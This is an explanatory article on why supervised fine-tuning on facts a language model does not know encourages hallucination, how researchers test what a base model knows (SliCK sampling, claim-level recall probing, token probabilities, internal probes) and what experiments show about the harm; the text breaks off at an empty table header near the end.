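# Fine-tuning language models to answer only within their own knowledge

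## How fine-tuning can teach a model to guess

Large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, sometimes answer factual questions with hallucinations, statements that are plausible but false. One of several causes is fine-tuning, the later stage of training in which developers show the model example answers to imitate. If those examples contain facts the model never learned, imitating them may teach it to state things it does not know. Some training methods are designed to prevent this by keeping a model's answers within the knowledge it already has.

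### Pre-training, fine-tuning and adapters

Language models are first pre-trained on a very large body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. It has learned many facts, because storing the name of France's capital, for example, helps it predict sentences about France. But it is still awkward to use because, as Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, it may answer a question or continue with more questions, since both occur in ordinary writing.

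Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corrects this. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with an example response, the training answer, and continue training on the pairs. The objective stays the same as in pre-training. For a prompt $x$ and a training answer made of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, Welleck (2025), in the lecture slides *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the next-token loss as

$$\mathcal{L}(y_{1:T} \mid x) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

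where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. A term is small when the model gave a high probability to the token in the training answer, and large when it gave a low one. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the model had any grounds for that token. Standard SFT means minimising this loss on the training answers exactly as they come.

Fine-tuning can change every weight in the model or only a small number of added ones. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains only added weights, called an adapter. Beside a large weight matrix $W$, the trainer places two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. The model computes with $W + BA$, and training adjusts only $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter adds 131,072, less than one per cent. Because the adapter is separate from the original weights, a trainer can attach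 it, remove it, or put a second adapter on top. Two-stage training depends on this separation because it stores facts in one adapter and the way of answering in another.

### One answer, two lessons

Every factual training answer teaches a model both a fact and some answering skills. A fact is a particular piece of information, such as a birth year, and learning it helps with one question and perhaps a few closely related ones. Answering skills carry over from question to question. They include replying to a question instead of continuing the list of questions, giving a year when someone asks "when", and setting out a biography in a sensible order. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) call the facts and skills "two intertwined signals". They also include skills that are easy to overlook, such as knowing when to answer at all and how confidently to present a claim.

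The division between knowledge and skill is not perfectly clean. Becker and colleagues note that writing a haiku, which looks like a pure test of skill, also requires knowing that the form has three lines and a fixed pattern of syllables. But the distinction is clear enough to be useful for birth years, birthplaces and film titles.

*Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard example. A fine-tuning set pairs the question "When was John Estes born?" with the answer "1987", but the name never appeared in the model's earlier training data. Fine-tuning still raises the probability of "1987" after that question, and it can do so in two ways. The model may store the fact, which lowers the loss on this question alone, or it may become more likely to name a plausible year whenever a question asks for a person's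 date of birth, which lowers the loss on every such question in the set. The second change, which teaches the model to guess, is easier to learn and more general.

Suppose a fine-tuning set asks for the birth years of many people unknown to the model, that the years are spread evenly over a century, and that each year is a single token. The model can do no better than to give each year a probability of 1/100, for a loss of ln 100, or about 4.6, per question. If it instead puts half its probability on "I don't know", each year gets 1/200 and the loss rises to about 5.3. Because no answer in the training set is "I don't know", training drives the probability of that reply towards zero.

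One reader of Goldberg's essay asked why a model should learn to lie from answers that are all true. The answer "1987" is true of John Estes, but training on it teaches a model that doesn't know the year to produce one anyway. The model then does the same for the next unfamiliar name, and in the invented example above, that year will be right about one time in a hundred.

### Where the idea came from

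The general form of the argument is older than ChatGPT. Leo Gao (2021), in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated*, considered behavior cloning, which means training a system to reproduce what a human demonstrator did. The demonstrator may know things that the system does not. A person with good common sense rarely stops to ask a common-sense question, and a model trained to imitate that person will ask just as rarely, although it has more need to. Gao put the consequence in one line of probability. If $h$ is the information that only the demonstrator had, the imitator's output follows

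$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

and drawing an output from $P(x)$ amounts to drawing a value of $h$ from the model's prior and then acting as if it had observed that value. In the case of John Estes, $h$ is the birth year. Whoever wrote the training answer had looked it up; the model puts a random draw where the looking-up was and keeps the confident tone.

Gao stressed that this failure is silent, since there is no sign that anything was missing. He also described the reverse case, in which a model that has more knowledge than its demonstrator gathers information it does not need. This wastes effort and hides what the model can do, though he thought it less dangerous. He saw the hallucinations of GPT-2 and GPT-3 as examples of the silent failure. But he was writing about imitation in general, in which he included GPT-3's ordinary pre-training, and did not single out the facts in fine-tuning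 data.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained how fine-tuning can teach a model to guess in a 2023 talk called "RL and Truthfulness – Towards TruthGPT". According to The Decoder, he described the model's stored knowledge as a kind of graph of facts and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph. If the fine-tuning data asks for the genre of Star Wars and the graph already contains "sci-fi", the model learns to output what it has stored. If the data asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph lacks the answer "Solo", the model learns to output an answer it has not stored. The people who write the training answers usually cannot tell whether the model has stored them. Schulman thought the same problem would arise when another model writes the answers, and he predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's output would imitate its way of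 answering and hallucinate more.

Goldberg's essay followed in April 2023. He credited the argument to Schulman and said he was mostly repeating it in more words, but he made it more precise in two ways. First, he limited it to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge, which excludes creative writing and tasks where the prompt supplies the text to work from. Second, he distinguished two possible results of training a model on an answer it doesn't know. If the model merely memorises the question and answer, the training does no harm but little good, because fine-tuning is meant to affect questions outside the training set. If the model generalises from the example, it learns to make things up. Goldberg also warned that a model trained on a second model's replies may learn to say "I don't know" about things that it knows but the second model did not.

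The argument proceeds by cases, and its harmful case rests on an empirical premise, that models generalise from unfamiliar examples and do not just store them. Goldberg's description of the argument as provable is therefore too strong. Commenters on the essay questioned the premise. One observed that Schulman's reasoning is easiest to accept if fine-tuning leaves the stored facts alone; when training updates all the weights, it may add the new fact, as pre-training does. Another cited OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, in which fine-tuned models hallucinated less than both the base model and models trained further with reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and receives scores for them.

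The InstructGPT result is weaker evidence against the conjecture than it looks. It compares a fine-tuned model with one that had no fine-tuning, but the conjecture is about whether unfamiliar answers in the fine-tuning data have a different effect from familiar ones. SFT could reduce hallucination overall even if the unfamiliar answers increased it. The objection about stored facts is harder to dismiss by reasoning alone, and nobody in the exchange had an experiment to settle it in 2023, though controlled tests followed in 2024.

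### Two failures under one name

Those tests did not all measure the same thing, because "hallucination" refers to two different failures in this literature. A model may invent an answer it never knew, as when it supplies a birth year for John Estes. Or it may lose an answer it knew, so that the fine-tuned model gets a question wrong that the base model got right.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) give examples of both starting points. They questioned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, many times. When they asked who founded Science of Mind, its most probable answer was always the correct one, Ernest Holmes. When they asked where Benedict is located, it never gave the answer in their dataset, Hubbard County, and instead gave Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. A fine-tuned model that credits Science of Mind to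 somebody else has lost an answer the base model knew, while one that places Benedict in New Mexico has invented an answer to a question the base model couldn't answer either.

The Benedict replies also show that a model can guess before any fine-tuning. Gekhman and colleagues put four example questions and answers before each question, so the prompt encouraged an answer, and the base model gave one. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala argues on theoretical grounds that pre-training by itself encourages hallucination. Unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning data therefore make hallucination worse, but removing them all would not eliminate it.

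Losing known answers and inventing false ones need different measurements. Gekhman and colleagues measure loss by testing accuracy on questions outside the training set, reasoning that the model has to answer these from knowledge it had before fine-tuning. A fall in accuracy then shows that the model has lost answers. Accuracy doesn't measure invention, because "I don't know" and "Texas" are both marked wrong when the correct answer is "Hubbard County". Becker and colleagues check whether the claims in a model's longer answers are true, which catches both kinds of error but doesn't distinguish between them. The conjecture from Gao, Schulman and Goldberg is about invention. The claim that training on unfamiliar facts might also damage answers the model already had is separate, and evidence for it supports their conjecture only indirectly.

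### How often leading models guess

The strongest models still often make up answers. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark launched in October 2026, tests factual recall across fields such as law, health and software engineering. It has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. This measures how often a model that lacks the right answer gives a wrong one when it could have abstained (said that it did not know).

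Wide knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for a low hallucination rate on the benchmark. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, has the best accuracy, 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so about 12% of its answers are wrong. Dividing that by the 21% that are not correct gives a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 51% to 63% because the published scores are whole numbers. The lowest rate is 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The next lowest is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

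A model can answer more questions correctly than its predecessor and still hallucinate more. On the benchmark's earlier version, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, compared with 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. The gain and the loss cancelled out in the overall score. None of these figures isolates the effect of SFT, because such models go through several further kinds of training. But they show that the tendency to guess varies a great deal between models, which suggests that training choices strongly affect it.

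### Where a trainer can intervene

The argument so far points to four places where a trainer can act:

- The data. The trainer can find out which facts the base model lacks and drop or rewrite the training answers that contain them, as Becker and colleagues do.
- The order of training. Liu and colleagues teach the missing facts first and the answering skill afterwards, so that the training answers are no longer unfamiliar when the model has to imitate them.
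- The weights that may change. Freezing part of the model, or penalising movement away from its earlier behavior, limits how far new examples can overwrite old knowledge.
- The reward for abstaining. Vempala argues that later training encourages guessing when it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. Goldberg suggested a very high score for a correct answer, a modest one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer, and warned that the balance is hard to get right, because a model can also learn to say "I don't know" too often.

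## Measuring what the base model knows

A trainer has to find out which facts are unfamiliar to the base model before cutting them from the training answers, teaching them in advance or replacing them with "I don't know". Tests usually infer this from the answers the model gives or from the probabilities it assigns to an answer that someone else wrote.

### Asking one question 170 times

For short factual answers, the most thorough test is SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge), which Gekhman and colleagues built for their experiments with PaLM 2-S. It needs questions with a single correct answer, such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" Each prompt starts with four solved examples of the same type, here four other capitals. The choice of examples affects the reply, so the procedure uses ten prompts, each with a different random set of four. For every prompt the model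 produces:

- one greedy answer, taking the most probable token at each position (temperature 0)
- 16 sampled answers, drawn at random with a preference for probable tokens (temperature 0.5).

An answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. The method computes the share of correct answers, $P_{\text{Correct}}$, separately for the 10 greedy and the 160 sampled answers, and these two shares determine the question's category. The last column gives each category's share of the 81,700 questions in the training pool.

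| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Real example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | all correct | any result | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | some correct | any result | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | 25% |
| WeaklyKnown | none correct | at least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | 17% |
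| Unknown | none correct | none correct | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | 34% |

In an invented example, the question is "Where was Ada Brandt born?" and the correct answer is Lübeck. If three of the ten greedy answers and 38 of the 160 samples are Lübeck, the greedy share is 0.3 and the sampled share is about 0.24, so the fact is MaybeKnown. If none of the greedy answers but four of the samples were Lübeck, it would be WeaklyKnown. It would be Unknown only if none of the 170 answers were Lübeck.

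One correct answer is enough to keep a question out of the Unknown category, so lucky guesses can put questions in WeaklyKnown. A model that guesses correctly 1% of the time has about an 80% chance ($1 - 0.99^{160}$) of getting at least one correct answer in 160 independent samples. The results by question type fit this. Only 364 of 7,890 questions asking which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 4,170 of 7,921 questions about birthplaces. PaLM 2-S surely knows more about countries, but there are also far fewer countries than birthplaces to guess from.

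The procedure takes a lot of compute, with 170 inference steps per question and more than 15 million for the full dataset. The Unknown label proved reliable in testing. Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five different sets of questions and tested it on questions that shared no subject or answer with the training questions. If the base model really lacks a fact, the fine-tuned model should still get it wrong. Accuracy on Unknown test questions never rose above 3.2%, whether training stopped early or ran to the end. With early stopping, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was at least 95%. Using fewer than ten prompts gave worse labels, since the fine-tuned model then answered more of the supposedly unknown questions correctly.

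Exact matching marks some correct answers wrong. Gekhman and colleagues read 100 answers that had failed to match and found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were right but more general or more specific than the reference. A model that always writes a name differently from the dataset could be marked wrong all 170 times on a fact it knows.

### Testing the claims in a long answer

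SliCK has no obvious way to handle a training answer of several paragraphs, which may contain twenty facts and has no single correct wording. For their method Recall Rewrite, Becker and colleagues therefore test each claim separately. They used 3,468 English prompts and answers from Open Assistant 1, a crowd-written set of conversations, and the procedure runs as follows:

1. A second model, gpt-5-mini, splits the answer into claims. It sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions and conclusions drawn from the prompt.
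2. For each remaining claim, gpt-5-mini writes five questions that make sense without the original conversation.
3. The base model answers each question twice, at temperature 0.5.
4. gpt-5-mini marks each of the ten answers as entailing the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.

Let $e_j$ and $d_j$ be the numbers of entailing and contradicting answers to question $j$. The claim counts as known if

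$$\#\{j : e_j \geq 1\} \geq 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \geq 1\} \leq 2.$$

The base model's answers to at least two of the five questions must support the claim, and its answers to no more than two may contradict it. The first condition protects against a question whose wording gives the answer away. The second allows for questions so open that a different answer is also correct.

One training answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of Qwen3-4B's answers put the figure at 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. All five questions produced contradicting answers and no supporting ones, so the claim counts as unknown even though it is true.

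The claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596 is a less convincing case. Seven answers supported it, easily meeting the first condition. But three answers, each to a different question, named the wrong city (Lwów, Kraków and Lublin). That was one more than the rule allows, so the claim was labeled unknown, even though nine of the ten answers had the right year. A nearly identical claim, that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596, passed with four supporting answers and no contradictions, because its questions happened to name Kraków as the old capital.

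Of the 39,853 claims that needed stored knowledge, 79.4% counted as known for Qwen3-4B and 80.7% for OLMo 3 7B. These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. For Qwen3-4B, the share falls to 62.3% if a single contradiction rules a claim out, and to 53.6% if three questions must each get two supporting answers. It rises to 84.7% if contradictions are ignored. The base model and the test questions are the same in every case, so the percentage of its training claims that a model "knows" means little without the rule used to count them.

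Becker and colleagues also looked for known claims that the test had rejected. Of the 8,199 claims it classified as unknown, 392 (4.8%) had support from at least six of the ten answers, like the claim about Warsaw. Another 1,575 (19.2%) failed even though no answer contradicted them. The base model may lack some of those facts. Other claims failed because of wording. One was about a "large language model", and gpt-5-mini marked eight answers as unrelated because they described language models without the word "large".

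The calls to gpt-5-mini cost $43.98, mostly for writing the questions, not including the cost of running the base model. That is cheap for 3,468 examples, but at the same rate a million examples would cost nearly $13,000. Becker and colleagues say that large training sets will need a cheaper approximation.

"Unknown" also means different things in the two tests. A fact that the model gets right in one answer out of ten fails recall probing, but SliCK would almost certainly class it as WeaklyKnown or better.

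### Reading the probabilities

Token-probability scores don't require questioning the base model repeatedly. The trainer runs the model over the training answer and checks how much probability the model gives to each token.

The raw probabilities are hard to interpret, because a word can be improbable for reasons that have nothing to do with the facts. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, point out that a model may be unsure what to talk about next, or which synonym to use, as well as which piece of information is right. Their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to keep only the uncertainty about the information. For each word, it takes the model's most probable alternatives and puts each in the word's place. A separate classifier then judges whether the new text entails the original,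 contradicts it or does neither. The score for word $x_j$ is

$$\text{CCP}(x_j) = \frac{\sum_{\text{entail}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}{\sum_{\text{entail or contradict}} P(x_j^k \mid x_{<j})}$$

where $x_j^k$ are the alternatives, including the original word itself.

Suppose the text is "He trained as a doctor", and at the last word the model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.30, "physician" 0.10, "dentist" 0.15, "lawyer" 0.05 and "child" 0.20. "Physician" means the same as "doctor", so their probabilities are added together, giving 0.40. "Dentist" and "lawyer" contradict "doctor", so they count only towards the total, which is 0.60. "Child" is excluded because "He trained as a child" is a different kind of statement. The word's score is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67, compared with a raw probability of 0.30. To score a whole claim, CCP multiplies the scores of its words, leaving out function words such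 as "the", and subtracts the product from one. A high claim score therefore means low certainty. Becker and colleagues instead describe CCP as giving high values to known claims, so anyone reusing the code should check the direction.

*Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2025) introduced UNIT, a fine-tuning method that uses this score to sort the claims in training answers. Claims below the 75th percentile count as certain and the rest as uncertain. Because the cut-off is relative, UNIT labels about a quarter of the claims uncertain however much the model knows, even if the training set is full of well-known facts.

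CCP is also a weak guide to whether a claim is true. Wu and colleagues looked for the best threshold for separating true from false claims in their models' answers. Balanced accuracy (the average of the share of false claims caught and the share of true claims let through) reached only about 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't directly measure how well CCP detects missing knowledge, since a model can be confident of something false. Becker and colleagues raise a more direct objection, that the score depends on a claim's wording and its position in the answer. If an earlier sentence has said that a poet died in 1950 at the age of 40, the model can give a high probability to "1910" as the birth year without ever having learned it. Asking a separate question, as in recall probing, avoids this problem.

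*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is true or false. Larger models were well calibrated on true/false and multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. The paper also describes models trained to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer, before seeing a proposed one. These predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

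To use P(True) on training data, a trainer substitutes the reference answer for the proposed one and treats a low score as a sign that the model doesn't know the fact. This takes one short query instead of 170. Gekhman and colleagues compared it with SliCK in a preliminary test. When both methods labelled the same number of questions as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered far more of the questions P(True) had labelled unknown than of those SliCK had. On that evidence SliCK is the better test, but the comparison judged both methods by whether the model later produced the correct answer, and SliCK itself works by sampling the model's answers.

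### When the model has the fact but cannot recall it

These methods take a model's failure to give or endorse the correct answer as a sign that it lacks the fact. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2). For each of about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it had not come up. They then measured knowledge as the share of all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher.

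The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. When asked which company produces the Volvo B58, Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and "Volvo Buses" never appeared in 1,000 samples. Two of the candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three of those pairs. A probe, a simple classifier whose input is the numbers the model computes internally, did so in all eight. The researchers had trained the probe on other questions, so it could not have learned this fact in training.

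Across the three models, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40% higher than the best score from the models' outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Sampling more answers does not close the gap. For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In about one in six of these cases (9% of all questions), the probe still ranked the correct answer first, so the model held enough information to pick it out. SliCK would label nearly all of these facts Unknown. Among the scores based on outputs, P(True) did best in every setting, which suggests that models can often recognise an answer they don't produce.

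Recognising an answer is easier than recalling it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a more demanding test, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. A fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original text up to that point. It counts as known if the model can also answer four questions about it without that text, two of them in reverse. For example, the model must be able to say where Oasis played their first gig and to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

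GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 26–34% without reasoning first, so most of their failures to answer were failures of recall. Smaller models encoded fewer facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Most published fine-tuning experiments use models between those two sizes, so the facts they label "unknown" include some the model never encoded and some it encoded but cannot recall. The facts tested here came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to favour in pre-training, so models probably fail to encode more obscure material more often.

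Recall failed most often for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it directly recalled only 84.6% of the encoded facts from the first group and 63.3% from the second. Reverse questions were also harder. GPT-5 scored 74% on them, compared with 82.9% in the original direction. Rewording a question made no significant difference, so testing a fact with five paraphrases may add little. It is better to ask about the fact in the direction the training answer uses it.

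Letting a model reason before it answers recovers many of these facts. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and only 5–20% of those that were not encoded. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) switched reasoning on and off in the same models and sampled up to 100 answers per question. On one benchmark, reasoning nearly doubled the share of questions that Qwen3-32B got right at least once.

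Part of the gain from reasoning comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The rest comes largely from recalling related facts. The model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but it could after listing the first nine. But the model may invent the related facts. Answers were correct 41.4% of the time when every fact in the reasoning was right and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of that difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

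Even models that already reason may not recall as well as they could. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of questions by adding an instruction to think step by step. Reinforcement learning also improved access to stored facts.

Failure to recall a fact does not show that the model lacks it, but a trainer mainly needs to know whether the fine-tuned model will be able to recall it in use. The test should therefore allow reasoning only if the fine-tuned model will reason before answering. A fact that the model can reach only after a page of reasoning is not available when it must answer at once. "Unknown" here means that the model could not recall the fact under the conditions of the test.

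### What a wrong label costs

When a test wrongly labels a fact as unknown, the trainer needlessly removes it, as with the date in the answer about Warsaw. A model trained on many such answers may learn to say less than it could. Replacing the whole answer with "I don't know" does more harm, because the model then learns to refuse a question it could have answered. The mistake matters less in two-stage training, where the trainer only spends some effort teaching a fact the model already knew.

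If a fact is wrongly labelled as known, it stays in the training answer, and the model is still trained to state something it cannot recall. This pressures the model to guess, which the labelling was supposed to prevent.

Even a fairly accurate test can discard many known facts. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are unknown to the model, close to the share Becker and colleagues found, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly rejecting 10% of the known ones. It removes 260 claims, of which 80, or almost a third, were known. Of the 740 it keeps, only 20 are unknown. A trainer who removes individual claims can perhaps accept losing those 80, but one who turns rejected answers into refusals has more reason to use a lenient test such as SliCK's, which calls a fact unknown only after the model fails 170 times.

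## How much harm unfamiliar facts do

Gekhman and colleagues used SliCK labels to build fine-tuning sets for PaLM 2-S that differed only in how many of their facts were new to the model. Each set held 6,142 question-answer pairs of 12 types, such as where a person was born or which label represents a musician. The share of Unknown questions varied from none to all, while the mix of question types stayed the same. Training changed all of the model's weights and ran for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model reproduced every training answer.

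The test set had 10,481 other questions of the same 12 types. About a third were Unknown, so accuracy could not rise far above 67%. For the same reason, a fall in accuracy reflects correct answers the model lost rather than answers it invented.

### The damage comes as the model learns the new facts

The model learned the Unknown examples more slowly than the Known ones. When half of the training set was Unknown, test accuracy peaked when the model had learned most of the Known examples and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. As it learned the rest, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%.

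To check whether long training alone caused this fall, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained on the rest. Fifty epochs then did very little harm. With the Unknown examples left in, the fall after 50 epochs grew with their share of the data. But at the best stopping point, deleting them made almost no difference, so an unfamiliar example seems to be nearly harmless until the model learns it.

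A linear regression, fitted to results from every epoch and every training set, puts numbers on this:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{Unk}}}{|D|}$$

Here $|D|$ is the size of the training set, and $N_{\text{Kn}}$ and $N_{\text{Unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning another tenth of the training set adds about 0.7 percentage points to the predicted accuracy if those examples are Known and subtracts about 0.8 if they are Unknown. Examples the model has not yet learned don't affect the prediction. For a fully learned set, the formula predicts 44.2% accuracy if every example is Known and 28.6% if every example is Unknown. It accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.86$).

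The true relationship may not be a straight line. The formula's prediction is too low for a fully learned set that is half Unknown (36.4% predicted, 38.8% measured) and too high for a set that is entirely Unknown (28.6% predicted, 25.8% measured). Two points cannot establish a curve, but they suggest that the damage accelerates when few known examples are left.

The harm also reached types of question that the model had not trained on. Gekhman and colleagues tested seven such types, including who founded a company and who wrote a book, after discarding five that were too similar to the training types. On these seven, the coefficients were +3.2 for Known and −3.0 for Unknown, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. Accuracy fell by at most 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the training types. So learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model somewhat worse at naming the founders of companies it knows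 about.

### Facts the model half knows are the most useful

Gekhman and colleagues also trained on one SliCK category at a time, again with 6,142 examples. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Best stop" is the epoch with the highest accuracy on a separate set of development questions. The last two columns give the fully trained model's accuracy on test questions that the base model always or sometimes got right.

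| Training examples | All questions, best stop | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs | MaybeKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| Unknown only | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

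Training only on Unknown facts did the most harm. The model answered 95.6% of the 2,464 HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the best stopping point but only 55.8% after 50 epochs, a loss of about 980 correct answers.

Surprisingly, MaybeKnown examples were better training material than HighlyKnown ones, with overall accuracy of 43.6% compared with 40.5%. Nearly all of the gain came on MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy at the best stopping point was 69.9% instead of 60.1%, while accuracy on HighlyKnown questions barely fell. Practice at recalling facts that are hard to retrieve seems to help with other facts of that kind. Keeping only the facts the model always gets right would therefore discard the most useful training examples.

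WeaklyKnown examples are harder to judge. A model trained only on them scored 3.8 points lower after 50 epochs than at its best stopping point. That drop is smaller than the one with Unknown examples, but not negligible.

### Two cheap remedies

These results support two simple precautions. One is early stopping: the trainer tests the model on development questions after each epoch and keeps the version that scores highest. In these experiments that happened after 5 to 10 epochs, before the model had learned many of the Unknown examples. The other is to delete the Unknown examples before training, which protected the model even over 50 epochs. (Relabelling them "I don't know" also prevented the decline.)

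Early stopping is easier than deleting unfamiliar examples because it doesn't require labeling which examples are unfamiliar. But Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may be less effective when a training set covers many tasks with different best stopping points. Suppose factual accuracy peaks after two epochs while translation keeps improving until the sixth. Stopping after two would give up some of the improvement in translation, while stopping after six would teach the model more of the unfamiliar facts. Deleting the unfamiliar examples avoids this conflict.

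These experiments used only PaLM 2-S. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the pattern on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. The models lost about 15 points on known facts, but not when the researchers left out the unknown ones.

Unfamiliar facts can do harm even in a short training run. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models for a single epoch. They sorted questions into five groups by how often the base model completed the fact correctly, and scored each fine-tuned model by its average accuracy across the groups. Llama 3 8B scored 45.5% after training on 1,920 examples that it had never completed correctly, and 57.5% after training on the same number that it had completed correctly between a quarter and half of the time.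 The best-known examples gave 53.9%, so here too the half-known facts were the most useful. The gap between never-correct and half-known examples was 14 points for the much larger Llama 3 70B, so the larger model was no less affected.

Enlarging the training set in a single-epoch run has much the same effect as adding epochs to a longer run. Llama 3 8B scored 8.9 points lower after training on 1,920 never-correct examples than after training on 240. A trainer who cannot label the data can still check whether the model learns the format just as well from a smaller sample.

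None of this shows that a model becomes more inclined to invent answers. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) come closer to that question. They trained small models, of about 44 million parameters, from scratch on biographies of invented people. As soon as the models learned facts about particular individuals, before any fine-tuning, they also began making overconfident predictions about people they had never encountered. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on new people, the facts already stored deteriorated quickly.

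### When a whole type of fact is new

In Gekhman and colleagues' mixed sets, every question type contained the same share of unfamiliar facts. Real training data is rarely so even. For example, a company might fine-tune a model on general questions that it can mostly answer, plus a few hundred about the company's own products that all involve facts unfamiliar to the model. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when unfamiliar facts are concentrated like this in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*.

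The researchers made up 3,000 people, combining English first names with Chinese surnames, and gave each one a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. Darreus Hsiao, for example, was born in 1974 and studied dentistry at Zhejiang University. Before fine-tuning, they continued pre-training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on reworded biographies of 2,000 of these people. They then used half of the 2,000 for known facts in fine-tuning and the other half for test questions. The remaining 1,000 people, who had no biographies in the pre-training data, supplied the unknown facts.

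This collection, called Biography-Reasoning, removes most of the guesswork from labelling because the researchers decided what the model would see. Its drawback is that its people, such as Darreus Hsiao, are invented, while most new facts in practice concern subjects that a model already has some information about. For example, a model may have information about a politician but not her birthplace. Gekhman and colleagues decided against using invented facts partly for this reason.

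The comparison model trained for three epochs on known facts of all four types. In four other runs, the researchers replaced all the facts of one type with unknown ones and left the other three types alone. Accuracy on the replaced type fell by about half, though every test question concerned a fact from the biographies the model had already studied:

| Type made entirely unknown | Accuracy with known facts | Accuracy with unknown facts |
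|---|---|---|
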